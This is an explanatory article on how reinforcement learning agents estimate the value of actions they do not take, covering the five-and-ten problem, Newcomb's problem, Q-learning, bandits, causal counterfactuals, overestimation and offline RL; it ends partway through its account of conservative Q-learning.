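# How reinforcement learning agents value actions they do not take, and what happens when the environment predicts them

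## Why choosing requires values for actions that are not taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn to make decisions from reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Programs that play Go, robot controllers and the later training stages of large language models all use reinforcement learning.

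To choose well, an agent needs to estimate what would have happened if it had taken the options it rejects. Claims about what would have happened if something had been different are called counterfactuals. People easily make them about their own actions, but researchers have had difficulty specifying exactly how a machine should. An agent that can reason about its own code may prove absurd things about the options it rejects, and when the environment predicts the agent's behaviour, it is unclear what acting differently would change. Reinforcement learning agents make these estimates by other methods, which do not resemble proofs.

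### States, actions and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and the rule may be random. After each action, the environment produces a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the vocabulary with a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and can move up or down. The run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and all other moves earn 0.

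The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third move contributes 0.81. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy points out that 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

Three further quantities build on the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better than usual the action is. For the middle cell, with γ = 0.9, two different policies give these figures:

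| Policy | V | Q(down) | Q(up) | Advantage of down | Advantage of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move down | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Toss a fair coin in every cell | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.153 | +0.225 | −0.225 |

Moving down is the same physical act in both rows, but its value differs because it depends on everything the agent does afterwards. An agent that will then move at random gains less from a good first step.

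The 0.729 in the upper row matters most here. An agent that always moves down never moves up, so 0.729 is the value of an action the agent never takes. This value is still well defined, because Q is the value of taking a given action once and following the policy afterwards. Here, the agent would move up once and then down three times, so the reward would arrive on the fourth move, discounted to 0.9³.

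To choose the best action, an agent must compare its options, so it also needs values for the actions it does not take. In each state, the optimal policy takes the action with the highest optimal action value. An agent that knows only that moving down is worth 0.9 can't tell whether to move down, because moving up might be worth 2. Reward measures only the action the agent took, so it does not provide the missing values.

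In the column of cells, the missing number comes from the description of the environment, which is a function that takes any state and action and returns a next state and a reward. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent in this position "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. The game takes button presses and returns images, and Alexei can consider what any sequence of presses would do without having to think about himself. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is part of that world and takes only one action in it, so she has no function that accepts her possible actions as inputs.

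### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem is the smallest known case in which this difference causes trouble. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill from a table, but not both, so it should take the ten.

Now suppose that the agent knows its own source code and reasons well enough to work out what that code will do. It concludes that it will take the ten. To confirm that this is the better choice, it asks what it would get from the five. The usual tool for such questions is conditional probability, the probability of B given A:

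P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Let A be "the agent takes the five" and B be "the agent ends up with five dollars". The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A). The agent is certain that A is false, so P(A) is 0. P(A and B) cannot be larger than P(A), so it is also 0. The conditional probability is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Because the agent is certain it won't take the five, it has no value for that action to compare with its other options.

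The definition of the action value uses the same vertical bar, since it is an expected return given that the first action is a. If the bar meant ordinary conditioning on what the agent does, the value of moving up in the column of cells would also be 0/0 for an agent that always moves down. The value is defined because the environment's specification includes the response to "up", regardless of how often the agent moves up. Emmy has no such specification.

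Because hardware can fail, an agent could assign every action a nonzero probability. This avoids dividing by zero, but it can still give a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent with damaged circuits can expect many other misfortunes, so the expected outcome conditional on going right is bad, and the agent goes left. Nothing in this calculation depends on what lies at the end of the right-hand path, so the conditional expectation exists but does not estimate the value of choosing that path.

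### How a correct proof leads to the smaller bill

Conditional probability is not the only option, and an agent might instead use logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe a pair of short programs. The universe program looks at the agent's output and returns 10 if it was 10 and 5 if it was 5. The agent program has access to the text of both programs, and spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences with this form:

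"If the agent outputs 5, the universe returns x; and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent outputs 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and 10 if its time runs out first. Given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the five dollars, even though one would expect the search to fail because ten dollars is more than five.

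In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So when A is false, the whole sentence counts as true, whatever B is. For example, "If Paris is in Peru, then two and two make five" counts as true because Paris is not in Peru.

The other fact is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) explains it using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P" for some sentence P, then it can prove P itself. If it could prove that conditional for every sentence, it could therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own reliability in this sense, even though what people have proved from the Peano axioms has always turned out to be true.

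To prove the theorem, assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S had a proof, the system could prove that S is provable, and combining this with S would give a proof of P. The system can therefore prove that if S is provable, then P is provable. By the assumption, it can also prove that if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can then prove that S is provable, and P follows.

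In the following argument about the agent at the table, let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns 5; and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof of P or of some other sentence that favours the five. In P itself x is 5 and y is 0, so the test is met.
3. The agent therefore outputs 5, and the universe returns 5. The first half of P is true.
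4. The agent does not output 10. The second half of P begins with a false condition, so it is true as well.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use nothing beyond the text of the two programs, so the proof system can carry them out. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof that favours the five and takes it.

The reasoning is valid, and the proof system has proved nothing false. Because the agent takes the five, the condition "if the agent outputs 10" is never met, so in the logician's sense both "if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 0" and "if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 10" are true. The agent needed the second statement, which can be read off the universe program, but it acted on the first. A longer search would not have helped, because it only makes the agent more certain to find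 the proof of the first statement.

Step 2 relies on Löb's theorem, which concerns provability without limit, but an actual program stops searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. Critch wanted to show that programs that can prove things about each other can use the same kind of argument to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary self-interested players betray each other. A self-fulfilling proof can therefore help or harm, depending on which sentence it makes true.

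### Is the agent rigged?

One could object that the program is biased towards the five by design, since it takes one action if it finds a proof and the other if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant concede this and consider a fairer design, which searches for any proof about which actions lead to which payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes the action shown to have the higher payoff. In the simple universe this agent takes the ten, because the proof of the correct payoffs is very short.

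The honest proof gets longer as the universe gets more complex, while the self-fulfilling proof hardly grows. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) already made this point. (cousin_it is the LessWrong pseudonym of Vladimir Slepnev, and UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal on which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) Suppose the branch of the universe program that leads to the ten dollars contains a long, complicated calculation. An honest proof must work through that calculation, but the self-fulfilling proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on what happens in a branch the agent does not enter. If the branch turns out to pay 0 instead of 10, taking the five is the correct choice, but the agent may make it for the same bad reason.

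In the main example in cousin_it's post, a second program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks line by line before acting on it. If the second program searches only for a proof that the inferior action is best, Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one, and the proof will pass the agent's check. Checking that the proof is valid therefore does not protect the agent, and a careless choice of which proofs to search for first could do the same damage as a malicious one.

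Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem more exactly to the comparison with actions not taken, which a maximizer cannot avoid. An agent that acts only once it has proved "if I take this action, I get at least seven dollars" cannot make this error. To take the five, it would need to prove that taking the five brings at least seven dollars. Taking the five would make that statement false, and a sound system proves no false statements. This agent never has to consider an action other than the one it takes, but it also does not look for the best option. With a threshold of four dollars, it could take the five without any error in its reasoning. Fallenstein shows that the problem returns when the agent compares options, even in a modest design that keeps a fallback option and departs from it only for something provably better. If the fallback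 is the ten, a self-fulfilling proof that the ten is worth 1 leads the agent to abandon it for the five.

### Spurious counterfactuals

Demski and Garrabrant call the general pattern a spurious counterfactual. The agent wrongly rates an action as bad, so it never takes the action and never discovers the error. In the proof-based case, avoiding the action also makes the offending sentence true, which is worse than preserving the error.

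The same pattern can arise without logic. Suppose a simple learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each bill, happens to take the five-dollar bill first, records a 5, and from then on always takes the bill with the higher estimate. It will keep taking the five, so it will never discover that its estimate of 0 for the ten-dollar bill is false. Unlike in the logical case, though, making the learner take the ten just once would correct the error, because it would see the 10.

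People seem to avoid this mistake, at least with banknotes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is partly luck in which option people make absurd predictions about. Someone who knows they will take the ten may, when they try to imagine taking the five, think only "I'd have to be blind". That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the option they were right to reject. The formal agent fails because it makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option. According to Demski and Garrabrant, nobody yet understands how people usually keep their predictions sensible where it matters.

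### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees on the right answer to the five-and-ten problem, and the puzzle is how to compute it. In a second family of problems, people disagree about the answer itself. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds a thousand dollars. The other is closed. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. If it predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, it put a million dollars in that box. If it predicted that the agent would take both, it left the closed box empty. The predictor has now gone, and the agent knows all of this.

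The argument for taking one box is that people who do so get more money on average. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box leave with an average of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for those who take both. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction will therefore prefer to take only the closed box.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place. The closed box either contains the million or doesn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Either way, taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more. A friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both, whatever was inside. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the objection that two-boxers end up poor. They argued that the predictor has simply arranged to reward irrational people, which is no argument against being rational.

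Two-boxers and one-boxers both estimate the value of an action the agent will not take, but they hold different things fixed. Two-boxers keep the contents of the closed box the same and vary only the action, while one-boxers let the contents vary with the action because the forecast depended on what kind of agent would choose. This disagreement did not arise with the column of cells, where rewards depended only on the agent's move. In Newcomb's problem, rewards also depend on the agent's policy, through the forecast. A copy of the agent can have the same effect as a forecaster. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether, when two robots with identical code and experience each face a choice, one of them should reason as though it were controlling both.

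A reinforcement learner estimates the value of taking the ten-dollar bill by averaging past rewards or extrapolating from similar situations. It does not use proofs about its source code, so Löb's theorem does not apply. But the learner that got stuck on the five-dollar bill did not use proofs either, and in Newcomb's problem an average of past rewards mixes the effect of the action with the effect of what the predictor expected. It is unclear whether learning from experience removes the problem of counterfactuals or only hides it.

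## How Q-learning gives an untaken action a value

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 Cambridge PhD thesis, is one of the earliest methods for learning action values from experience. The learner needs no description of its environment. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. The entries start at arbitrary values, and the learner updates an entry each time it tries that action in that state.

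### The update

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′,b)]

The reward r is what the agent has just received. The term max_b Q(s′,b) is the largest entry for the new state across all available actions b. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from that state. The discount factor γ shrinks this value. The expression in square brackets is therefore a new estimate of the return, which adds the reward from one real step to the table's discounted estimate of everything after it. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. All other entries stay the same.

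The Q-learning update uses the maximum value among the next state's actions, whether or not the agent goes on to take the action with that value. In the column of five cells, suppose the agent has already learned that moving down from the lowest inner cell is worth 1, and all its other entries are still 0. It now moves down from the middle cell and receives nothing. The bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so with α = 0.5 the entry for moving down from the middle rises from 0 to 0.45. Even if the agent then moves back up, the update has credited the move down from the middle with a follow-up that the agent never made. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call such follow-ups "hypothetical" actions.

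A related method, SARSA, uses the entry for the action the agent picks next, which here is the 0 for moving up. Expected SARSA averages the entries for the possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which gives 0.5 for a coin-tossing agent. Both methods estimate the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy.

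An action's value depends on what the agent does next, and Q-learning assumes that the agent will do the best thing. This assumption can change which action looks better. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, with γ = 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent behaves optimally from then on. If the agent will instead explore half the time, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a wrong move loses a lot of reward.

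### When the table becomes correct

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges, with probability 1, to the true optimal action value, provided that:

- the environment has finitely many states and actions, and fixed rules under which the average reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action (a Markov environment);
- rewards are bounded and γ is below 1;
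- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state-action pair, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number;
- the agent stores its values in a table, because the guarantee lapses for other representations, such as neural networks.

A learning rate of 1/(k + 1) on the k-th trial of a state-action pair satisfies the fourth condition. The rates sum to infinity, so the agent can correct a starting error of any size, and their squares have a finite sum, so the noise in individual rewards averages out.

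The proof uses an imaginary card game, which also shows what determines each entry in the table. Each step of experience has a card listing its state, action, reward and next state. The cards form a stack with the newest on top, and the bottom card lists the initial values. To play action a in state s, a player works down the stack to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the learning rate used at that step. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state listed on the card, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value for that state and action, and the game ends.

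Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the Q-table are exactly the best expected scores in this game, and that the game comes to resemble the real environment as the stack grows. A Q-value is thus the best expected score available from joining pieces of past experience. An agent that has gone from A to B and, separately, from B to C can value the route from A to C without having travelled it in one trip. If the agent has never tried an action in a state, no card matches, and the action keeps the value the programmer gave it at the start.

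The theorem puts almost no restrictions on how the agent behaves during learning. The agent could pick actions at random forever, and its table would still converge to the values of the best policy, which it never follows. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to verify a convergence proof of this kind for an agent that gathers all its data with one fixed policy.

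The condition that the rules stay fixed is more restrictive. It excludes the version of Newcomb's problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

### Choosing actions while still learning

An agent that always takes the action with the largest entry is greedy. A greedy agent uses what it has learned, but it may stop trying some actions. Two common rules add some randomness to the choice of action.

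Under ε-greedy selection, the agent takes the action with the largest entry with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly among all its actions. With m actions, each of the others has probability ε/m. Under softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its entry:

P(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls the randomness. A high temperature makes all actions nearly equally likely, and a low one makes the choice nearly greedy.

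Softmax and ε-greedy agents differ in how often they test an action whose value they underestimate. With entries of 5 and 0 and τ = 1, a softmax agent takes the lower-valued action about once in 150 choices. If the lower entry were −5, it would take that action about once in 22,000 choices. The more a softmax agent underestimates an action's value, the longer it takes to test it. An ε-greedy agent tests the action equally often in both cases.

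Exploration makes the agent keep taking actions that it estimates to be worse. Singh and colleagues show that ε can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of visits to the state, while the agent still tries each action infinitely often in any state it keeps revisiting. Its behaviour then approaches the greedy choice while its values approach the correct ones.

### The five-and-ten problem as a bandit

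A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem with a single state, in which each action, or arm, pays out immediately. The name comes from slot machines. There is no next state to evaluate, so the update shrinks to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

The five-and-ten problem can be written as a bandit with two arms, one paying 5 and the other 10. The simple learner that got stuck on the five is a greedy Q-learner with Q($5) = 5 and Q($10) = 0. It keeps taking the five because each update changes only the value of the action taken, and the value of the five is already correct. A proof in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) also uses the fact that an arm's score stays constant while a greedy learner does not select it.

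Now let the learner be ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.6. Exploration is spread evenly over both arms, so it takes the ten with probability 0.05 in each round. On average this happens after 20 rounds, and the chance that it has not happened within 100 is about 0.6%. When it does, the values change as follows:

| Choice | Why | Reward | Q($5) | Q($10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 5 | 0 |
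| $5 | largest entry | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $10 | exploration | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| $10 | largest entry | 10 | 5 | 8.4 |
| $10 | largest entry | 10 | 5 | 9.36 |

A single trial is enough here because the learning rate is above one half. With α = 0.1, the learner would have to try the ten seven times before the ten's entry passed 5, which would take about 140 rounds at one trial per 20 rounds. After the switch, exploration costs the learner an average of 25 cents a round, because it still takes the five one time in 20.

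When payoffs are random, a learner can fall into the same trap without a starting value of 0. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) recalls the textbook case. Two arms pay either 0 or 1, and the learner begins with one sample of each. If the better arm happens to return 0 and the worse one 1, a greedy learner never tries the better arm again, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the worse arm's average always stays above 0. If the arms pay out 90% and 50% of the time, this happens in one run out of 20.

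Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that greedy learners fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples. In their own model, a long line of users each make several choices, see all earlier results, and explore only for their own benefit. They found that in every version of their two-armed problem, there is a positive probability that the group gives up on the better arm after a limited number of tries. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the analysis to learners that know how the arms' rewards are related. A few misleading early samples can make such a learner settle on a "decoy" arm, whose later rewards remain consistent with its mistaken beliefs about the other arms.

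Greedy learning can still succeed. Singh and colleagues point to a world-class backgammon program and to lift-control systems, all trained without deliberate exploration. Banihashem and colleagues mention theoretical results in which enough variety in the situations a learner meets can replace exploration.

The learner could also correct a wrong estimate by favoring arms it has rarely tried. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the upper confidence bound rule, which applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The learner adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to each arm's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times it has tried that arm, and takes the arm with the highest total. A neglected arm's bonus keeps growing, so the learner eventually returns to it.

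### Two ways to be stuck on the five

The greedy learner and the proof-searching agent both avoid the ten and so never see what it pays. Trying the ten once would correct the learner but not the proof-searching agent. If someone handed that agent a ten-dollar bill and let it choose again, it would search the same program texts and find the same proof, because the search does not use past payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant stress that more learning does not remove the error. Writing random exploration into the agent's code would change the program texts, and therefore what the agent can prove, but it would also create other difficulties.

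### What kind of counterfactual a Q-value is

Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort questions about cause and effect into three layers. The first, "seeing", covers what an observed action indicates about the outcome, written P(y | x). The second, "doing", covers what would follow if something set the action to x, written P(y | do(x)). An example is "What if I brake hard?" The third, "imagining", covers what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, as in "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?"

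A Q-value belongs to the second layer. Formally, do(x) means deleting whatever normally determines the action, setting the action to x, and leaving the rest of the model alone. This is why an action that the policy never takes still has a value. That value is an average over everything that could follow when the agent takes the action in a given state, not the outcome that would have occurred in one particular round.

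A learner can know the Q-values of two slot machines without knowing what the machine it did not play would have paid in a given round. For example, two casinos could each have two machines and toss a hidden coin every round. In the first casino, both machines pay on heads and neither pays on tails. In the second, the left machine pays on heads and the right one on tails. Each machine pays half the time in both casinos, so a learner that pulls one lever per round ends up with the same Q-values in either. But if the left machine has just paid, the right one would certainly have paid too in the first casino, and certainly would not have in the second. The learner cannot tell which casino it is in, however long it plays this way.

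With a model of the hidden causes, one can sometimes work out what an untaken action would have led to in a single case. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a simplified sports example in which a healthy player close to the goal scores with a shot exactly when the goalkeeper is unfit. The goalkeeper is unfit half the time, so a shot is worth 1/2. Suppose the player passes instead, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must then have been unfit, so the player would certainly have scored by shooting.

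The calculation updates beliefs about the hidden facts from what happened, then sets the action to the alternative and predicts the result. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight counterfactual and show that averages, even averages of the agent's own experience, are not in general enough to compute it. It matters for judging whether a past action caused a result, but an agent deciding what to do next does not need it, because the outcome is not yet known.

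### Why an agent can learn causes from its own experience

A Q-value is the return expected if the agent takes an action, but Q-learning estimates it from records of the rewards that followed each action. These can differ, usually because of a confounder, a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. For example, people who visit the doctor are ill more often than people who don't, but staying away from the doctor does not make anyone healthier.

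Schulte and Poupart show the effect in the same sports example. Players shoot only when they are healthy and close to the goal, injured players never score, and half of all players are healthy. A coach studies recordings that show positions but not injuries. In the recordings, half the shots from close range succeed. If the coach concludes that everyone close to the goal should shoot, only a quarter of the shots will succeed, because half the players will be injured. A player who learns from their own games avoids this mistake because they know whether they are healthy. When they are healthy and close to the goal, half their shots succeed, whether they chose to shoot or someone ordered them to.

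Schulte and Poupart build a general argument on this contrast:

1. An agent that learns online, by acting in the environment itself, learns from the same observations that guided its actions.
2. It therefore observes every cause of those actions, apart from any private randomness.
3. No hidden common cause can then link its actions to its rewards.
4. Among occasions with the same observations, the average reward that followed an action therefore equals the average reward that setting the action would produce.

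An ε-greedy agent fits the argument, since its internal coin toss affects the action but has no other route to the reward.

Bareinboim and colleagues similarly prove that once the agent sets its actions by a policy based on what it observes, no hidden factor influences both the actions and the rewards. They trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Farmers tended to apply pesticide to their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was, so Fisher assigned it to plots at random. Bandit theory makes the same assumption. In *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026), for instance, choosing an arm stops any hidden cause from influencing the action. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when a learner only receives recordings of someone else's behaviour, hidden factors can still influence both the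 actions and the rewards.

The argument assumes that the learner takes into account everything that influenced its choice, including any memory or belief it acted on. The observations must also come before the action and not result from it. Schulte and Poupart mention a driving program whose record lists its own brake light alongside the traffic, so that an effect of braking looks like a reason for it. Finally, the data must contain the action. The greedy learner has no confounding problem, but because it never takes the ten, it has no rewards from that action to average.

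Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that seems to challenge the claim that agents know the causes of their own actions. In their "greedy casino", hidden factors, including whether a gambler is drunk, influence both which of two machines the gambler is drawn to and how often each machine pays out. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and those who go against it win 45%. Inspectors who assign machines by coin toss mix the two cases equally, so they find that both machines pay out 30% of the time. This is the correct average result of making gamblers play either machine, but it doesn't show the best strategy, which is to notice which machine one is about to play and switch to the other.

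Schulte and Poupart reply that people may not know what drives their urges, but a computer program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to the program can know what caused its choices. This argument is convincing for a program that records all its inputs. A program that discards some of them may, like the gambler, not know what caused its choices. It can use the remedy that Bareinboim and colleagues propose for the gambler and treat its intended action as another observation.

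A predictor is harder to handle because the policy then affects both the action and the reward, and the policy changes as the agent learns.

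## How generalization values actions that were never tried

A Q-table leaves an untried action at the value the programmer gave it. Tables also become impractical when there are more states than an agent could visit, as in a video game where every arrangement of pixels is a different state. For such problems, researchers replace the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network returns a value for every state and action, including those that never occurred during training.

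### Where the value comes from

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games from screen images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) study a version with about 1.5 million parameters, which takes the last four frames as input and outputs one value for each action. The actions share most of these parameters, so training on one action in one state also changes the values of other actions in other states.

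A function with a single parameter can show the effect. Suppose an agent has taken one-, two- and five-dollar bills but never a ten, and it values a bill with face value x at Q(x) = wx. The three trials fix w at 1, so the agent values the ten at 10 and takes it at the first opportunity. A greedy agent that stored its values in a table, all starting at 0, would never have taken it.

The trials don't settle the value of the ten, though. The function

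Q(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 5)

matches all three trials exactly, whatever c is, and it values the ten at 10 + 360c. With c = −0.025 that is 1, and with c = 0.1 it is 46. The value depends on the form of the function and on how training adjusts it, because the agent has no observation of the ten.

The same is true of a large network. DQN adjusts its parameters to reduce the average of

[r + γ · max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]²

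over recorded steps. The value that training corrects, Q(s,a), always belongs to an action the agent took. An untried action b can enter only through the maximum, as part of the target, and no term compares its value with a reward. A network can therefore give high values to unfamiliar inputs "without any corrective signal", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it.

### Why the largest estimate is usually too high

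Taking a maximum introduces an error of its own, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 only when both estimates are too low, so it averages 0.5.

The bias grows with the number of actions. Suppose m actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest estimate is below x only if all m estimates are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)^m. The largest estimate therefore averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

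Overestimation can occur without random noise. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues took ten equally good actions and fitted a polynomial to the exact value of each at a sample of states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

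The Q-learning update uses the largest estimated value in the next state, so it passes any error in that value back to earlier states. In practice, the errors differ between actions, so they can change which action has the highest estimated value. If every value rose by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of values, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. Set A picks the action that looks best in the next state, and set B supplies that action's value. The sets swap roles at random. In the two-action example, set A tends to pick an action that it overestimates, but set B's error for that action is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average error is 0 instead of 0.5. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the best action's value, because set A sometimes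 picks an inferior action and set B then supplies that action's lower value.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose. Their version of the remedy, Double DQN, picks the action with the current network and values it with an older copy that DQN already keeps. The median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

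An older copy of a network shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of values with mostly shared parameters, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Overall, this agent scored 31% higher than Double DQN. Two entirely separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but raised the score by only 23%.

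An agent that keeps acting can correct many overestimates, because it takes the actions it overrates, gets less reward than expected and lowers their values. It can't correct underestimates this way, which is how the greedy learner got stuck on the five-dollar bill. An agent that cannot act during training can't correct either kind of error, and taking the maximum over its estimates tends to select the overestimates.

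### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, trains an agent on a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. It is useful for problems such as robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Q-learning looks well suited to offline training because its update does not depend on who chose the recorded actions.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that value estimates for untried actions can be badly wrong. They used a simulated hopping robot and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and a second to output actions with high estimated values. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent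 trained on a million steps of an expert's behavior. It soon began choosing actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error: unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data. With limited data, the samples can also misrepresent how likely each next state is, and the loss gives most weight to situations that were common under the old policy, even if they would be rare under the new one.

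A small example with one state and two actions, A and B, shows how the values can diverge. Every reward is 0, so both actions are worth 0, and the data contain only A. The network has one parameter, w, and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 1.1w. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, B has the higher estimate, so the target for A is 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. Fitting A to this target raises w to 1.089, which also raises the estimate for B and therefore the next target. After 100 rounds, the estimate for A is about 5,000. An agent that could act would take B, and fitting B to the same target would multiply w by 0.99 each round, so the estimates would shrink towards 0.

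Values stored in a table cannot diverge like this, but untried actions still distort them. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on fixed data finds the optimal values of an altered environment, much like Watkins and Dayan's card game. In this environment, any unrecorded action ends the run and gives as its reward the starting value that the programmer arbitrarily assigned to it.

They fix this by taking the maximum only over actions that appear in the data for that state. If the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete runs, the resulting policy does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that gathered the data. For a robot with a continuous range of movements, they trained a model to propose actions similar to the recorded ones and let the agent choose among these. This was the only method they tested that matched or beat the recorded behaviour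 in every task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on several Atari games. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that gathered the data, and a version of the restricted method did best.

### Making unseen actions look bad

A learner can also keep all actions available and lower the values of those that the data do not support. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does this by adding a penalty to the usual squared error. For each recorded state, the main version of the penalty is

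α · [log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions]

The first term is a smooth approximation to the maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest action values in the state. The second term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the usual squared error also keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of other actions.

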